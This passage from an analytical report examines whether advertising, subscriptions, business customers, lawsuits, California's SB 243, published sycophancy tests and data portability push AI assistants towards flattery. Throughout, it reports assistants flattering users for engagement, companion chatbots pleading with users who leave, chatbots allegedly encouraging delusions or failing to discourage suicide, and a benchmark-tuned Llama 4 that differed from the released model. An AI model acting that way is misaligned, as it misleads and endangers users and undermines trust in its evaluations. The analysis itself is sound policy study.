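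Keeping advertisements out of the answers removes advertisers' most direct means of influence, but OpenAI still earns more when people use ChatGPT more. A user may see no advertisements while she talks about her loneliness, but if sympathetic answers bring her back every day, she will see some when she asks for recipes. The promise about time spent doesn't rule out targets for how many people return each day, like the one in the "Code Orange" memo a few months earlier.

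By August, most advertising campaigns used bids per click or bids aimed at a result such as a purchase, so OpenAI earns more from users who go ahead with a plan than from users who drop it. If the café owner decides to keep her job, she won't click on an advertisement for an espresso machine.

OpenAI said in March that advertising had not affected its measures of users' trust. Such measures would probably not detect an increase in flattery, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the affirming assistant more than the disapproving one.

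None of this shows that advertising has made ChatGPT more flattering. OpenAI released its most notorious flattering update more than nine months before the first advertisement appeared. Outsiders could look for an effect by asking the same questions on Go and on a tier without advertisements. But this comparison would miss the effect if OpenAI used the same model for both tiers and advertising had influenced its choice of that model.

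### Claude without advertisements

Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026, promising in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude would remain free of advertisements, including sponsored links beside a conversation. It gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. Any assistant should look for the cause, but one with advertisers would also have a reason to look for something to sell her. Anthropic argues that even advertisements kept separate from the conversation would reward a company for making people stay longer and return more often, although the most useful conversation may be short.

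Altman called Anthropic "dishonest" and said that it made an expensive product for "rich people", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI COO says ads will be ‘an iterative process’*. He said that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the whole United States. His point about free access is a fair objection to refusing all advertising, because someone who can't pay may be better off with a good assistant that shows ads than with a few free messages a day from one that doesn't. Anthropic acknowledges that refusing ads has drawbacks and says that other companies might reasonably choose differently.

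#### Can users rely on these promises?

Users can easily check a promise of no advertisements, because they would notice the first one. They can't see whether advertising has influenced an answer, so OpenAI's promise of independent answers requires more trust.

Either company could change its advertising policy. Altman once called advertising a "last resort" (The Business Index, *Sam Altman Called Ads A Last Resort Now They're Worth $1 Billion*, 2026). According to Communicate, former OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig has warned about the commercial pressure on the company's advertising principles. Anthropic says only that it will explain its reasons if it ever needs to revisit its own policy.

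Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but outside shareholders can't force it to accept advertising. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest can elect a majority of the board. The founders and directors could still break the company's promise not to accept advertising.

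The promise has also cost Anthropic little so far. The company earned $16.3 billion from metered use and subscriptions in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). In the Sensor Tower data, Claude had about 22% as many individual users as ChatGPT. Even at ChatGPT's holiday rate of $3 per user, advertising would bring Anthropic less than $0.7 billion a year, or about 2% of its revenue. Its refusal is believable for now, but is weak evidence of what it would do if advertising could supply a third of its income.

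### Do subscriptions remove the motive to flatter?

Capozza and colleagues describe a model in which a social media platform funded only by advertising may profit from harmful content if that content keeps people engaged. A platform funded by subscriptions has less reason to do this because it needs people to renew. But they also point out that newspapers with subscribers still try to attract clicks, since they find new subscribers through social media and news aggregators. AI companies similarly find many of their subscribers among free users, whom they have to please first.

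Subscription renewals alone can reward flattery. Suppose a company makes its assistant slightly more agreeable and, out of every 1,000 users, ten who would have left stay for another year. If the users are employees whose firm checks the assistant's work, suppose instead that the firm notices more errors and cancels five accounts. The table combines these invented changes with realistic estimates of what a user is worth. The business figure is based on *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026), which puts average spending by business users who don't write code at just under $75 a month.

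| Who pays | Value of a user per year | Change in users | Gain to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers | $3 | +10 | +$30 |
| The user, at $8 a month | $96 | +10 | +$960 |
| A business that checks the work | $900 | −5 | −$4,500 |

The company that sells subscriptions gains 32 times as much from the same flattery as the one that sells advertisements. More agreeable answers might also make people use the assistant more and see more advertisements. If everyone saw 10% more, the gain from advertising would rise to about $330, only a third of the gain from subscriptions. At present prices, the main danger of funding an assistant by subscription is that each user who stays is worth so much.

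Subscriptions give firms better incentives than advertising does if people think harder about what they pay for than about what they use for free. Some people seem to, since the news readers were willing to pay for investigative journalism they seldom clicked on. But users of the affirming assistant in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study showed no sign of regret, so they would presumably have renewed a subscription.

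Subscription length may matter as well. If the café closes after four months, its owner will have renewed a monthly subscription several times before she learns that the advice was bad. With a yearly subscription, she would know before deciding whether to renew, but she would also have paid for eight more months of an assistant she might no longer want.

### Businesses as buyers of accuracy

Business customers create stronger demand for honest answers, because they can often test an assistant's work and lose money when it is wrong. They can also compare suppliers on thousands of tasks, whereas the café owner can judge an assistant's advice only by its results in one café.

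Business customers already supply most of Anthropic's income. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) put their share at 80% in June 2026, and Anthropic later reported in its filing that 11,900 customers had spent more than $100,000. OpenAI told Forlini that its business revenue had doubled in the third quarter. Both companies therefore have more reason than before to make models that get the work right.

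Businesses also respond when a product disappoints them or costs too much. Forlini reports that OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn, partly because GPT-6.2 was poorly received. One early tester advised people to use a rival model for coding. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), one chief executive calls the risk of business customers switching to cheaper models "existential". But if AI companies have to compete mainly on price, they may have less money to make models more candid.

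Consumers benefit if companies use the same model for everyone and train it mainly to satisfy businesses. But xAI sold businesses a more neutral Grok and kept the slanted one for the public. Anthropic has business customers, yet its models leaned towards the user in Conlon and Schwardmann's scan, as did every other company's. Training a model to find errors in code may also do little to make it candid with users about their quarrels.

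Businesses can't check everything, either. A manager who asks an assistant whether to buy a competitor may wait years to find out if its advice was good, and she may enjoy agreement as much as the café owner does. Some businesses also want assistants to flatter other people. A clothes shop that puts an assistant on its website profits when it tells customers that a coat suits them.

### Lawsuits over chatbot design

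Lawsuits can make harm to users costly for the company that causes it. Suppose that the slight increase in agreement in the last example leads to one more successful claim a year for every 10 million users, and that each claim costs $5 million. The added cost is $500 for every 1,000 users, which is more than the company could gain from advertising, so a company funded by advertising would drop the change. A company that sold subscriptions would still gain $460 for every 1,000 users.

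Several families have brought wrongful-death suits. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide blame the design of GPT-4o. They allege that OpenAI released the model without enough safety testing and that its memory, human-like manner and constant validation fostered dependence. They asked the court to order age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged the boy to seek help more than 100 times.

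Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in Florida after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the app's characters. In May 2025 the judge allowed her product-liability claims to continue where they concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the app's design had caused the death.

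Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida did in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with the states on common policies.

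The states mainly allege that OpenAI's product behaved differently from how the company described it. A court can judge that without deciding how agreeable an assistant should be. A company could respond by making its assistant safer, but it could also just promise less.

Liability addresses the kind of harm that market competition handles worst, severe harm to so few people that it barely affects an average. AI companies have an obvious reason to resist liability, and they can fairly argue that it is hard to prove what caused a suicide. Liability will do much less about ordinary flattery. The café owner is unlikely to sue over a compliment, and she would struggle to show that she would have kept her job without it.

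Liability could also make assistants less useful. A company that risks millions of dollars whenever a conversation about despair goes badly, but earns $3 a year from the person having it, may instruct its assistant to give a crisis line number and end the conversation. Some people would then lose support they can't get elsewhere, and no lawsuit would take their loss into account.

### California's companion chatbot law

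California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts chatbots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service. The definition may cover general assistants like ChatGPT as well as companion apps.

Under the law, a company must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must have and publish a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide, which includes referring people to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, and it must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's suicide prevention office. A person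 harmed by a violation can sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation.

These rules address confusion about what a chatbot is and neglect of users in danger. They hardly change what a company gains when its chatbot agrees with an adult. A companion chatbot can still plead with an adult user to stay when she says goodbye, as long as she knows that it is an AI. An earlier draft of the bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that requirement.

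The dropped provision would have come closer to addressing the motive behind flattery, and companion companies would have had the most to lose from it. It would also have been hard to apply, because good advice encourages people to come back too, and a court would have had to separate encouragement from usefulness. A narrower ban on emotional pressure at the end of a conversation would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could say goodbye to each app a few hundred times and read the replies, much as De Freitas and colleagues did.

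### Publishing tests of sycophancy

Published tests could reveal when a model chooses arguments from only one side, which users seldom notice. Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025) proposes that companies publish sycophancy test results before releasing a model, and that independent auditors check their models. It also proposes that companies log incidents publicly, notify users who received harmful flattery, and stop rewarding executives for designs that raise retention at the expense of safety. Georgetown Law thinks companies are unlikely to do this voluntarily, because the measures may conflict with how they make money.

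As in Egorov and Sonin's proposed test, the tester doesn't need to know the right answers. Suppose she gives an assistant the same 100 café plans twice, first as her own and then as a stranger's. If it approves 70 when she says they are hers and 45 when she says they are a stranger's, the difference of 25 shows that it changes its verdict to suit the person asking.

A small difference doesn't prove an assistant honest. One that approves 90 plans in both cases would score zero, and so would one that never gives a verdict. Testers would need to add questions with known answers, such as plans for cafés that opened years ago, and record how often the assistant avoids giving advice. They should also test the finished product, with its hidden instructions and memory.

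Companies would learn to do well on any test they could see in advance. Meta's specially tuned version of Llama 4 showed how much a tested model can differ from the released one. An independent tester could keep some questions secret and buy access like an ordinary customer. Testing would be cheap for a company the size of OpenAI but could burden a small one selling a new personality, especially if the law required a full audit before every system prompt change.

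The companies with the worst scores would resist publication most. Even if the scores were published, many users might ignore them. Chopra and colleagues found that news of one-sided reporting put readers off much less when the slant favoured their side. The scores might matter more to hospitals, schools and employers, who choose assistants for other people and don't enjoy the flattery themselves.

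### Letting users take their history with them

An assistant's memory makes it harder for users to switch to a rival. Data portability, which lets users take their saved history with them, would remove most of that difficulty. European data protection law already gives people a right to a machine-readable copy of the data they have supplied, but that right may not cover an AI company's own notes about a user. A stronger rule could require companies to transfer those notes too, in a form that rivals can use.

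The market leader has the most to lose from such a rule, since it holds the most histories, but it could also reasonably object on security grounds. A file of someone's conversations may contain her medical worries, her employer's secrets and her sister's side of a quarrel, and a thief who tricked her into transferring the file would get it all at once.

Portability makes it easier to leave an assistant but doesn't affect which one people choose next. It helps a candid assistant win users who want better advice, but it also helps a more flattering one win users who want more agreement, and that assistant would receive a detailed description of what they like to hear. A user could limit this by transferring facts such as her savings and rent but not the company's notes on her opinions and moods. Portability works best alongside published tests, which give people some idea of which rival is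 more honest.

### Who would decide what is honest?

Each of these remedies gives someone outside the company more power over what assistants tell people. A regulator who can punish flattery must have some idea of what an unflattering answer would be. That is easy to determine when a user gets a date wrong, but not when she asks whether abortion should be legal. If the model agrees with her, its answer may be flattery, or it may rest on good reasons.

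Officials may also have their own reasons for wanting a particular answer. The White House's vague requirement that AI be "neutral" already gives them some room to press for the answers they want. An attorney general who disliked an assistant's answers on immigration could call them deceptive and demand changes. Companies would have good reason to give in, since fighting a lawsuit costs more than adding a sentence to a system prompt. Every major assistant could then lean the same way, leaving users with no rival that includes what the others omit.

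Rules can reduce this danger by not regulating opinions. A regulator can require a company to disclose who pays for its assistant, to publish how much the assistant's answers change with the user's stated views, and to let people leave a conversation without emotional pressure. None of these rules requires the regulator to decide which opinions are correct. They would not stop a company from giving everyone the same slanted answer, but outsiders can already detect that slant and rivals can advertise against it.
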